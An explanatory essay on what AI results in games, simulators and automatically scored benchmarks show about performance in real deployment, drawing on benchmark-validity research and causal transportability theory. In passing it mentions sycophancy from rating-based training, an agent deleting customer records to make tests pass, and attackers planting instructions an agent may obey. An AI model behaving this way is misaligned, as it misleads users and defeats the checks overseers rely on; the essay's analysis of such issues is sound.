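# What AI success in games, simulators and automatically scored tests lets us infer about performance in the world

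## How games, simulators and scored tests came to stand for competence

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train and measure their systems mostly on tasks that a computer can set, repeat and score by itself, such as board games, simulated robots, mathematics problems with known answers, and programming exercises that come with tests. People then use the same systems in offices, hospitals and streets, where goals are vaguer and mistakes have consequences. Researchers have argued since the first chess programs of the 1950s about whether success in the first setting is good evidence about performance in the second.

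A *simulable clear-goal domain* is a setting where a system can easily attempt a task many times, usually on a computer, and a fixed rule scores each attempt. *Open deployment*, by contrast, is use in the world, where nobody fixes the tasks in advance, other people also act, and success is partly a matter of judgement.

Software has examples of both. Suppose an online shop charges some customers tax twice, which makes one of its software tests fail. These tests are small programs that run the shop's code and check its output. Fixing the bug means changing the code until the failing test passes and no other test breaks. Maintaining the shop for its customers is a different job, because someone has to decide which complaints matter, what to build next, and what to leave alone.

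| | Fixing a bug that has tests | Maintaining the product for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap resets | The code returns to its starting state in seconds | Restoring the old version does not bring back a customer who left |
| Unlimited trials | Thousands of attempts can run side by side | Each release happens once, to real users, and may take months to show its effects |
| Full records | Every edit and test result is on file | Much of what matters happens in phone calls, or in the heads of people who never complained |
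| Fixed scoring rule | The tests pass or they fail | Customers, managers and programmers disagree about what a good year was, and change their minds |

These properties come in degrees, and a task can have some without the others. Chess has them all. Share trading has a clear score (money) and excellent price records, but nobody can rerun a past trading day to see how a different order would have gone. A driving simulator can be reset as often as needed, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a passenger's comfort against a late arrival. Even the tax bug could be given to an AI system as a scored exercise only after people had noticed the double charge, decided it was wrong, and written a test for it.

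### How a score becomes a training signal

A *benchmark* is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed collection of tasks or data and a scoring rule set in advance. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that a benchmark is valuable as a proxy for performance in the world, since nobody can test a system on every input it will meet. A *simulator* is a program that computes how an environment, such as a road or a robot's surroundings, would respond to each action, so that a system can practise without breaking anything. An *AI agent* is a system that acts over many steps, taking in the result of each before choosing the next. Most current agents consist of a language model (a large neural network trained first to predict text) connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line.

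*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward. It makes small changes to the many numbers that control a neural network's behaviour, so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. With automatically checked rewards, a program assigns the reward by comparing an answer with the known one or by running software tests.

In a common, simple form of this training, the model makes several attempts at one problem, and the automatic grader gives attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward *r̄* from each reward, then makes each attempt more or less probable in proportion to the difference, *r*ᵢ − *r̄*. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for each passing attempt and −0.25 for each failing one. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from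 the problem. The procedure then moves to the next problem, and may cover a very large number of them.

This kind of training depends on every property in the table. The eight attempts must start from the same state and be inexpensive to run, the procedure must have a record of what the model did in each, and the grader must return a number. To train a model on maintaining the shop in the same way, a company would need eight copies of the same year with the same customers, and a final score for each that everybody accepted. Developers can also train on people's ratings of a model's answers. This works for vaguer goals, but ratings are slower to collect, and a rater's approval is itself only a proxy. Nguyen gives sycophancy as the familiar result, where chat models agree with the user at the expense of the truth.

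### The tasks that get tested are not a random sample

The features that make a task easy to measure also make it easy to train on. Nguyen describes a benchmark as turning performance into an explicit target, and researchers who keep working on an explicit target often reach it. Nguyen also suggests that today's systems remain poor at continual learning partly because it has no strong benchmark. Continual learning means adapting to new information over long periods without expensive retraining.

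A little arithmetic shows what this does to an average. Let *p* be the share of some job that consists of easily scored tasks, *S* the system's success rate on that share, and *U* its success rate on the rest. Success over the whole job is

*A* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*U*,

and someone who takes the test score for the whole is off by

*S* − *A* = (1 − *p*)(*S* − *U*).

Suppose scored tasks make up 30% of the job, and the system succeeds at 90% of those and 50% of the rest. It then succeeds at 62% of the job, 28 points below its test score, even if the test is flawless and nobody cheated. *U*, the success rate on the unscored work, is hard to measure because nobody has a cheap way to score that work, which is also why the test left it out. Evaluators have started to measure it, for instance with paid freelance jobs that people judge, but the process is slow and somewhat expensive. The formula doesn't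 require *U* to be lower than *S*. The selection effect gives a reason to expect that it is, but no estimate of the gap.

The effect is much older than reinforcement learning on language models. In the 1960s Daniel Bobrow wrote STUDENT, a program that solved algebra problems stated in English, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that it "understands English". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined the program in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a long critique of the field. Bobrow had openly chosen algebra because a restricted context makes question-answering much simpler. STUDENT cut sentences into pieces at cue words such as "times" and "equals", turned the pieces into variables, and tried another way of cutting if the resulting equations had no solution. The restriction to algebra made the problems both checkable and solvable, whereas ordinary conversation offers no such check. Outside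 algebra problems, the method failed in odd ways. For example, STUDENT read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies".

### From chess to Go

The early optimists started with games because they believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that researchers could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere and then apply them elsewhere, as Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled (quoted in Open Philanthropy, 2016). According to John McCarthy, the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod called chess "the Drosophila of AI", after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance (quoted in Chess Programming Wiki, *Artificial Intelligence*). In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important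 new theorem. A year later Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from programs that already existed.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early full-time researcher in machine translation, had seen similar optimism in that field. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) granted that the first years had brought real progress and that an expert reader could often make good use of the rough output. Many researchers had concluded that a working system was close. But the many problems they had solved were the simplest ones, he argued, and the "few" that remained were very hard. On this account, the number of problems solved is a poor guide to how much work remains, because people solve the easy ones first.

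Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, found a pattern of early, dramatic success followed by sudden difficulty across the whole field. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but the chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus argued that this happened because intelligent activities do not lie on one continuous scale. In his view, computers could handle rote association, such as looking up words one at a time, and simple formal systems, such as noughts and crosses or checkers. They could make only a little progress on formal systems too large to calculate out, and none on everyday activities whose rules nobody can state, such as understanding natural language. He put chess and Go among the systems that were too large, despite their exact rules, so his line between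 easy and hard separated some games from others, rather than games from the world.

Dreyfus's 1972 book borrowed Bar-Hillel's name for the mistake, the "fallacy of the successful first step". Bar-Hillel had objected that getting a machine to do something badly is a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing the thing well. Dreyfus thought this too generous, because calling a result a first step already assumes that more steps of the same kind lead to the goal, and they might lead somewhere else. Steady improvement on a test goes some way to answer Bar-Hillel's objection, but no amount of improvement on the same test answers Dreyfus's.

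AI researchers pushed back. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of an argument that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. The chess program MacHack beat Dreyfus himself. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted this with some relish and added that old boasts and disappointments mattered less and less for judging the field's prospects.

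IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Nguyen notes that current systems also handle hundreds of languages and solve research-level mathematics problems. Dreyfus's classification was badly wrong about where digital computers would stop, but his criticism of the inference has held up better. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, and modern translation came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Neither was a moderate extrapolation from the chess and logic programs of 1958. The optimists' evidence at the time gave them little reason to expect these successes, although they were right that machines would eventually achieve them.

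The roboticist Rodney Brooks restated the objection in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). We judge people's general competence from samples of what they do. If a stranger gives good directions, we trust her to know how to pay on the bus as well. Brooks argued that we carry this habit over to machines, where it fails. A chess program outplays any human, yet it cannot explain in general terms why a kind of move is good, or teach a pupil except by serving as an opponent. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he added that a small rule change that a human player would adapt to easily would disrupt Deep Blue or AlphaGo. Researchers later beat very strong Go programs even under the normal rules, with strange play that a human would have seen through. Brooks also wrote that a program that captions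 a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" has no chance of saying whether a person can eat a Frisbee, but today's language models can do both.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built after AlphaGo, gave defenders of games a good reply. Given only the rules, one learning method reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. But Brooks's point was about the trained system, and AlphaZero's Go network plays only Go. The method carried over to other games, with a new network trained for each. It needs a game that can be replayed and a rule for deciding who won. Reinforcement learning has since worked very well on programming and mathematics, where software tests and answer keys serve as that rule. The record from games is therefore good evidence that such methods will succeed in other domains that can be simulated and have clear goals, and much weaker evidence about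 how they would do with the shop and its customers.

### What a rising score means today

Language models changed the argument because a single trained system now takes all the tests. People who see general ability in the results argue from this breadth. A developer can tune a model to one benchmark, but it is much harder to tune it to hundreds written by different people, some of them after the model's training had ended. If scores rise together on nearly all of them, the natural explanation is a common cause, most obviously a general improvement in ability. An early investigation of OpenAI's GPT-4, which Nguyen cites, concluded from the breadth and depth of the model's abilities that it was an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Some critics accept part of this argument. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object to companies that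 test narrow tasks and then announce "reasoning" or "understanding", but they accept that training methods which do better on benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, tend to produce better models for other tasks.

The opposing position is that test scores are systematically too high. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued this in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and in the written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She argued that test questions leak into training data, that models find shortcuts (accidental patterns in the questions that give the right answer for the wrong reason), and that evaluators seldom check whether a score survives small changes to the questions. Mitchell's group gave three 2025 reasoning models puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule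 behind some coloured grids, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The tests themselves also have faults. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and judged very few of them rigorous. About half of the papers didn't clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure, according to a summary of the review in Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*.

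The two camps contradict each other less than it seems, because their evidence bears on different quantities. Leaks and shortcuts are reasons to distrust *S*, the success rate on scored tasks. They do not show that *U*, the success rate on everything else, is low, so Mitchell goes beyond that evidence when she says that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a model can do in the world. Scores rising together on hundreds of benchmarks are strong evidence of an ability that spans scored tasks, but all of those benchmarks were included because they were easy to score, and adding another hundred of the same kind would reveal little more about *U*. Learning more about *U* requires a *bridging study*, which measures the same systems in both settings. For the online shop, researchers could rank several agents by the bugs they fix, give each a shop to look after for a year, and see whether the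 best bug-fixers also kept the most customers.

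## State the claim and the deployment it is about

Even the year-long shop study could not show whether an agent is "good at software". If the agent fixed most of the bugs but drove away some customers, its seller and a competitor could still disagree about whether it was good. Anyone who wants to judge a test result must therefore first replace the phrase with a claim that some observation could refute. The claim must also describe the deployment closely enough that two people watching it would agree on what happened.

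### What "good at" can mean

People use the phrase for at least five kinds of claim, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Example from the shop | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | The agent can fix a tax bug without help | One genuine success |
| Level | It fixes 60% of reported bugs | Many attempts at a representative sample of bugs, with every failure counted |
| Ranking | It fixes more of them than a rival agent | Both agents working on the same kinds of bugs under the same conditions |
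| Trend | The best agents fix more each year | The same measurement, repeated over time |
| Behaviour | It never deletes customer records to make a test pass | Observation where it has the opportunity and some reason to do so |

One success proves that an agent can do a task, provided that the answer was not copied from the training data, no person steered the agent through the hard part, and the automatic grader did not pass a wrong answer. Failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing a hundred times in a row. Failures also depend on *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and retries that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and other testers may be better at it. People later got computers to do much of what Dreyfus had listed as things they could not do. Claims that an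 agent never does something are instead easier to disprove than to prove. For example, one deleted customer record disproves the claim that an agent never deletes them, but a thousand runs without a deletion don't prove it.

A model may be able to answer an easy question without answering it reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across close variants of a question, those five averaged about 86%. Much of that drop is due to compounding, since four answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only about 89% of the time. The gap was far larger for weaker models, one of which solved nearly every group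 of related questions at least once but solved fewer than a fifth of the groups consistently.

Claims about an AI's behaviour are often too vague because people treat "safe" as a single quality. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that four safety benchmarks agreed no more than random orderings would in how they ranked the same twelve models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) likewise found that three such benchmarks put 18 models in different orders. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the benchmarks cover different acts. In some, a user asks the agent to do something harmful. In others, an attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. A model can refuse the user and still obey the attacker, so a claim about safety has to name the act and the circumstances.

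### Describing the deployment

In other sciences, *external validity* is the extent to which a study's result holds outside the conditions of that study. For example, a medicine that lowers blood pressure in Germany may not do so in Mexico, where diet and working conditions differ (*Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, 2023). In 1963 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley divided the question into populations, settings, treatments and measurements, in a passage quoted by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim in *External Validity* (2015). Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman call these four dimensions units, contexts, treatments and outcomes in *Elements of External Validity* (2023), and they fit AI systems well enough.

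| Dimension | Bug-fixing test | Looking after the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Units (the cases) | Bugs that already have a failing test | Complaints, half-formed requests, and bugs nobody has noticed |
| Treatment (the system, as people use it) | One model with one set of tools, perhaps with several attempts | The version the shop can afford, with staff who can overrule it |
| Outcome | The tests pass | Customers stay, and the code is no harder to change next year |
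| Context | A frozen copy of the code that nobody else touches | Live code, other programmers, and a Christmas rush |

Only some of the differences in such a table matter. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) traces most worries about external validity to effects that vary from case to case. If an agent fixed 60% of every kind of bug, the mix of bugs in the test would not matter. For the same reason, making a test look more realistic helps only where the unrealistic feature was affecting the result. Researchers in causal inference use a *selection diagram*, a causal diagram with added marks showing which mechanisms may differ between settings.

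Egami and Hartman also distinguish carrying over the size of an effect from carrying over only its sign. Suppose a trial finds that an agent saves programmers 20 minutes per bug. To claim the same saving at the shop, someone must show that everything affecting the saving is alike in the trial and the shop, or correct for the differences. The claim that the agent will save *some* time is much safer, because it fails only if the differences are large enough to turn the saving into a loss. That may be all the shop needs to know if the agent is cheap. If the agent costs as much per bug as 15 minutes of a programmer's wages, the shop also needs to know how much time it will save.

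### What the score is supposed to measure

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two claims about a hypothetical system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. One is that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The other is that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Accuracy on the textbook questions is a *criterion*, which testers can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a *construct*, an abstract ability that testers can only infer from what they measure.

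Five kinds of validity bear on the step from olympiad results to mathematical reasoning:

- *Content validity* is coverage. Olympiad problems are short and certain to have a solution, while mathematicians also have to choose problems and abandon false conjectures.
- *Criterion validity* is agreement with an outside standard. When the standard is a later outcome, such as success in research, this is *predictive validity*.
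- *Construct validity* is whether the score reflects reasoning and little else. Scores should correlate strongly with other measures of reasoning and weakly with, say, memorisation, and the sub-skills should fit together as theory predicts.
- *External validity* here means that the ability holds up when the format and setting change.
- *Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using the test. Developers chasing medals might neglect other kinds of reasoning.

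Salaudeen and colleagues find the textbook claim reasonable, partly because they think olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. These problems need only school mathematics, so the overlap in content is smaller than they suppose. The claim may well still be true, and a tester could settle it in an afternoon by testing the system on the textbook's problems.

The claim about reasoning has no such shortcut, although the evidence for it has improved. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Success of that kind is a second, very different measure that supports the claim. The miscounted coffee mugs are only weak evidence against it, because 73% of the wrong answers in that study were on visual perception. They are better evidence against the claim "expert-level at everything".

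A buyer can often use a test's scores to predict performance without settling what ability the test measures. Salaudeen and colleagues, drawing on the educational researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, argue that if olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, people can use them for that purpose while still disagreeing about what "mathematical reasoning" means. But someone has to have checked the prediction. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the benchmark's paper that scores predict later performance. They also quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same GPQA score can be good evidence of how a model will do on other multiple-choice science questions but poor evidence of how well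 it would diagnose patients.

### Whether rankings carry over better than levels

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*, which they write as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*. Their procedure is to state *I*, list the assumptions, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow *I* to what the evidence supports. When they applied this to ImageNet, they narrowed a claim about models' performance levels to one about their ranking.

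The main evidence is a 2019 experiment on ImageNet, a test that requires programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. By then, researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 images, repeating the original process as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the same labelling instructions. When they ran a decade's worth of models on the new test, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain only about one point of this. The loss was equivalent to roughly five years of progress.

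The order of the models hardly changed. The top model slipped to third and the fourth rose to first, but most stayed within a place or two. A straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

If years of tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, but they tended to lose slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were a little harder. They could almost restore the old scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

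The line also shows why rankings carry over more easily than levels. Suppose performance in deployment is *D* = *a* + *bT*, where *T* is the test score and *b* is positive. The test and the deployment then rank systems in the same order whatever the values of *a* and *b*, but predicting a system's level of performance requires knowing both values, which takes data from the deployment. This is Egami and Hartman's distinction again, because a ranking is the sign of a difference. In practice systems scatter around the line, and two systems whose scores differ by less than the scatter can easily rank in the opposite order in deployment.

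The computer scientist Moritz Hardt generalizes from results like these in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He calls model rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks because they replicate surprisingly well, while absolute scores do not. His strongest evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. Its makers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This helps explain how benchmarks could drive progress despite their faults; Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). But because the models were retrained, the result is evidence about the learning method. As with AlphaZero, a method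 can carry over to a new domain where the trained system would not, and a shop that buys a finished agent needs to know about that system.

Even for ImageNet, the agreement was weaker among the best models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), by Lucas Beyer and colleagues, corrected the test's labels and rescored the models. Old and corrected scores tracked each other closely for the weaker half of the models and less closely for the stronger half. Statisticians would expect something like this from a *restricted range*, because small chance differences decide the order when all the systems score about the same. The models that Recht and colleagues tested ran from 21% to 83% on the original test, which made their order easy to preserve. Buyers in 2026 usually choose among a few systems that score within a few points of each other.

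### Scores that rise together

The argument that models have a general ability because they improve on hundreds of different tests at once resembles a much older argument about people. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and inferred a *common factor*, a general ability that contributes to all the scores. Godfrey Thomson replied that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small abilities, some of which were shared with other tests. Predicting deployment depends on which explanation is right, because a single general ability would also help in the shop, whereas many small abilities would help only to the extent that the shop's work draws on the same ones.

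Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, provide some of the better recent evidence for a shared component. They estimated the part of each model's performance that persists across nine agent benchmarks, ranging from web browsing to customer service. This estimate also predicted results on benchmarks they had left out. They caution that this does not establish validity for every deployment. Both of the old theories could explain the result.

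*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues against reading scores as measures of a trait called intelligence. It shows that models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, do not always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is a weak objection to a common factor, because models could share one and still have particular strengths. The paper's definition of generality is more useful. It defines a model's generality as its average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, *E*[*f*(*t*)], where *f*(*t*) is its performance on task *t*. This definition does not require a hidden trait, but anyone applying it has to specify which tasks the deployment contains and how often each comes up.

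### Weak agreement between agent benchmarks

Hardt's contrast between rankings and scores also holds for agents within one benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used part of each of eight benchmarks to predict results on the whole. A rank correlation of 1 means two sets of results put systems in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Rank correlations stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, but the share of variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents ran on an unfamiliar *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions.

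Rankings are much less stable between benchmarks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes the design of the Exgentic study, which ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, by Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), reports that rank correlations between those benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Patel and colleagues want developers to rank agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between rank on the test and rank outside it. They also report on a contest for industrial maintenance agents, where the public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution. The execution figure is based on 13 teams and is compatible with anything from −0.64 to 0.45, so it shows very little. They cite the ImageNet retest as a case of rankings breaking down, but rankings largely held in that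 retest.

Some of the disagreement arises because tests differ in content. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of visual tasks for agents, had rank correlations of only 0.44 to 0.67 with three general question-answering tests. Its spatial planning section correlated at 0.895 with an interactive test of similar skills, although on just 12 models. Models also differ in how much practice they have had for each test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that two sets of mathematics problems ranked models differently, but the rankings became much more alike once every model had received some preparation for each set. A buyer who will use a model as it comes should care about the ranking without that preparation.

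The scaffold is a further cause, and longer tests do not remove it. Hardy and colleagues split the variation in results into lasting differences between models (σ²_M), models suiting particular tasks (σ²_IM), models suiting particular scaffolds (σ²_MA), and a remainder (σ²_e). With *n* tasks and *k* scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

*R* = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/*n* + σ²_MA/*k* + σ²_e/(*nk*)).

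Adding tasks shrinks every error term except σ²_MA/*k*. If σ²_MA is as large as σ²_M and there are two scaffolds (*k* = 2), the reliability *R* cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67, however many tasks the benchmark has. In their data, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Across benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for underlying models, but from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold. The shop should therefore compare the complete systems it could install.

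Rankings carry over better than performance levels, but mainly when the systems differ widely and the two settings require similar work. Every comparison here is between one scored test and another, so none shows that rankings hold in open deployment.

### A vague claim, rewritten

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that institutions write a "Validity Case" for any claim that affects people's lives, stating the claim, the evidence, the limits, the permitted uses, and what happens if the evidence fails. Its example of a well-scoped claim is that a program can detect a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors can define the disease, its signs are visible in the photographs, and the program agreed closely with eye specialists. The claim that a particular clinic should let the program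 guide treatment is separate and needs evidence from that clinic.

The shop can treat "this agent is good at maintaining software" in the same way:

> From January to June, this version of the agent, with these tools, will resolve at least 60% of the software complaints that our staff pass on. It gets one attempt per complaint, and a programmer must approve each change. A complaint counts as resolved if no customer reports the same fault within 30 days.

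This is a level claim, and it specifies the units, treatment, outcome and context. A bug-fixing score is relevant to it only if we assume that the complaints resemble the bugs in the test. If the agent resolved 45 of the first hundred complaints, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The shop should decide beforehand what it will do in that case, such as letting the agent suggest changes but no longer make them.

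## Map the differences and decide what can be carried over

The complaints that reach the shop will never exactly match the bugs in a test. Many of the differences are harmless, and arithmetic can correct for some of the others, but a few make a test score useless as a prediction. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory for sorting them, which they call *transportability*. It specifies when a causal result for one setting can be computed from an experiment in another, given stated assumptions about how the two differ. *Transporting* (2025), a primer, explains that epidemiologists distinguish this from *generalizability*, which is about whether a sample reflects the wider population it came from. A score on 500 bugs raises both problems, because the agent might do worse on another 500 bugs of the same sort, and it might also do worse on the different problems that the shop's customers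 report.

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats, meaning things that may go wrong, and rarely stated the assumptions under which a result would carry over. They think this is partly because citing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites colleagues to attack it. Arguments about AI benchmarks also often list threats without stating such assumptions. Any benchmark may fail to reflect real use, so that warning doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

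### Causal diagrams and the marks on them

A *causal diagram* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. A first diagram of the shop needs only three variables: how vague a task is (*Z*), whether the agent or a programmer handles it (*X*), and whether the work succeeds (*Y*). Vague tasks are harder, so an arrow runs from *Z* to *Y*. Another runs from *X* to *Y*, because the agent and the programmers differ in skill. A third runs from *Z* to *X*, because managers tend to give vague tasks to programmers.

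Behind the diagram stands one equation for each variable. The equation for success has the form

*Y* = *f*(*X*, *Z*, *U*).

Here *U* stands for every influence on success that the diagram leaves out, such as how well a programmer slept. Drawing the diagram doesn't require knowing the equations, because it records only which variables appear in each one. A missing arrow is therefore a definite claim. For example, leaving out the arrow from *Z* to *Y* would mean claiming that rewording a task never changes the result.

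The expression *do*(x) means that someone sets *X*, regardless of what normally determines it. In the model, this replaces the equation for *X* with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Suppose an agent solves 90% of clearly specified tasks and 40% of vague ones. If managers give it clear tasks nine times out of ten, the company's records will show that it solves 85%. That figure is P(y|x), the success rate on the tasks it was given. If 70% of all the company's tasks are vague and the company gives the agent every task, it will solve only 55%. That is P(y|do(x)). The company's records, though accurate, therefore overstate how well the agent would do if it were given all the work. Benchmark testers avoid this problem because they give the agent every task in the set.

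To compare two settings, Pearl and Bareinboim make a selection diagram by adding square marks labelled *S* to the original diagram. A mark points at every variable whose equation, or whose left-out influences, *might* differ between the settings. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) explain in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that an absent mark stands for the assumption that the same mechanism sets that variable in both. Anyone who draws a diagram without marks is therefore claiming that the shop and the test work alike in every respect. If every variable has a mark, nothing is assumed to be the same in both settings, and the test gives no information about the shop.

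The position of a mark matters more than the number of marks. A mark on *X* does no harm. The shop may have its own habits about who handles what, but the testers overrode such habits when they assigned the tasks. A mark that points straight at *Y* is the most serious, because the agent may do better or worse in one setting than in the other, even on identical tasks. If the only mark is on *Z*, the two settings contain different mixes of the same tasks, and we can correct for that with the right figures.

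### Reweighting by the kind of task

Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example concerns a medical treatment. Researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of the treatment in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the two cities differ only in whatever determines their mix of ages, the answer comes from this transport formula:

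P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z).

The asterisk marks quantities that belong to New York.

- P*(y|do(x)) is the probability of outcome *y* in New York if everyone there received treatment *x*. Nobody has measured it.
- P(y|do(x), z) is the same probability among people of age *z* in Los Angeles, which the trial measured.
- P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers who are of age *z*. A census supplies it, so nobody has to run an experiment in New York.
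- Σ_z means multiplying the two figures for each age and adding up the results.

The term P(y|do(x), z) has no asterisk because we assume that a 70-year-old responds to the treatment the same way in both cities. More generally, Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables *S-admissible* if the marks add no information about the outcome once we know the treatment and the values of those variables. The formula works for any S-admissible set that the treatment does not affect.

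Vagueness can play the part of age. Suppose that clear tasks make up 80% of a test but only 30% of the shop's work. The invented agent then scores as follows:

| | Test | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clear tasks (agent solves 90%) | 80% | 30% |
| Share of vague tasks (agent solves 40%) | 20% | 70% |
| Overall success | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80% | 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55% |

The agent is no worse at anything in the shop. The whole 25-point drop comes from the mix of tasks.

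Changing the mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. Another system that solves 84% of clear tasks and 50% of vague ones would score 77% on the test, three points behind the first system, and 60% in the shop, five points ahead of it. Rankings held in the ImageNet retest, but that retest didn't deliberately change the mix.

Reweighting also increases random error. If the test has 100 tasks, the score for vague tasks comes from 20 of them but counts for 70% of the forecast. The margin of error grows from about 7 points either way for the test score to about 15 for the shop forecast.

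Using the formula requires results for each kind of task, but developers often publish only an overall score. One exception comes from Mercor, a company that connects human experts with AI labs and runs its own benchmarks. For Mercor's *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from the company's accounting benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 attempts at four tasks and took less than ten minutes over each. Barton limits the finding to medium-length, well-defined tasks, so it supplies one value of P(y|do(x), z). An accounting firm would still have to find out what share of its work fits that description and get another figure for the rest. It would also have to assume that simplifying the tasks made no difference.

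### When length stands in for vagueness

The next medical example is similar, except that neither study recorded age. They recorded language skill instead, which is correlated with age but has no effect on the treatment or its outcome. Language skill differs between New York and Los Angeles. New Yorkers may be just as old but learn the language younger, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. Or they may differ in age, in which case the result needs correcting. Reweighting by language skill can still give the wrong answer, because New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same level. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that data on skill, treatment and outcome cannot show which explanation is correct.

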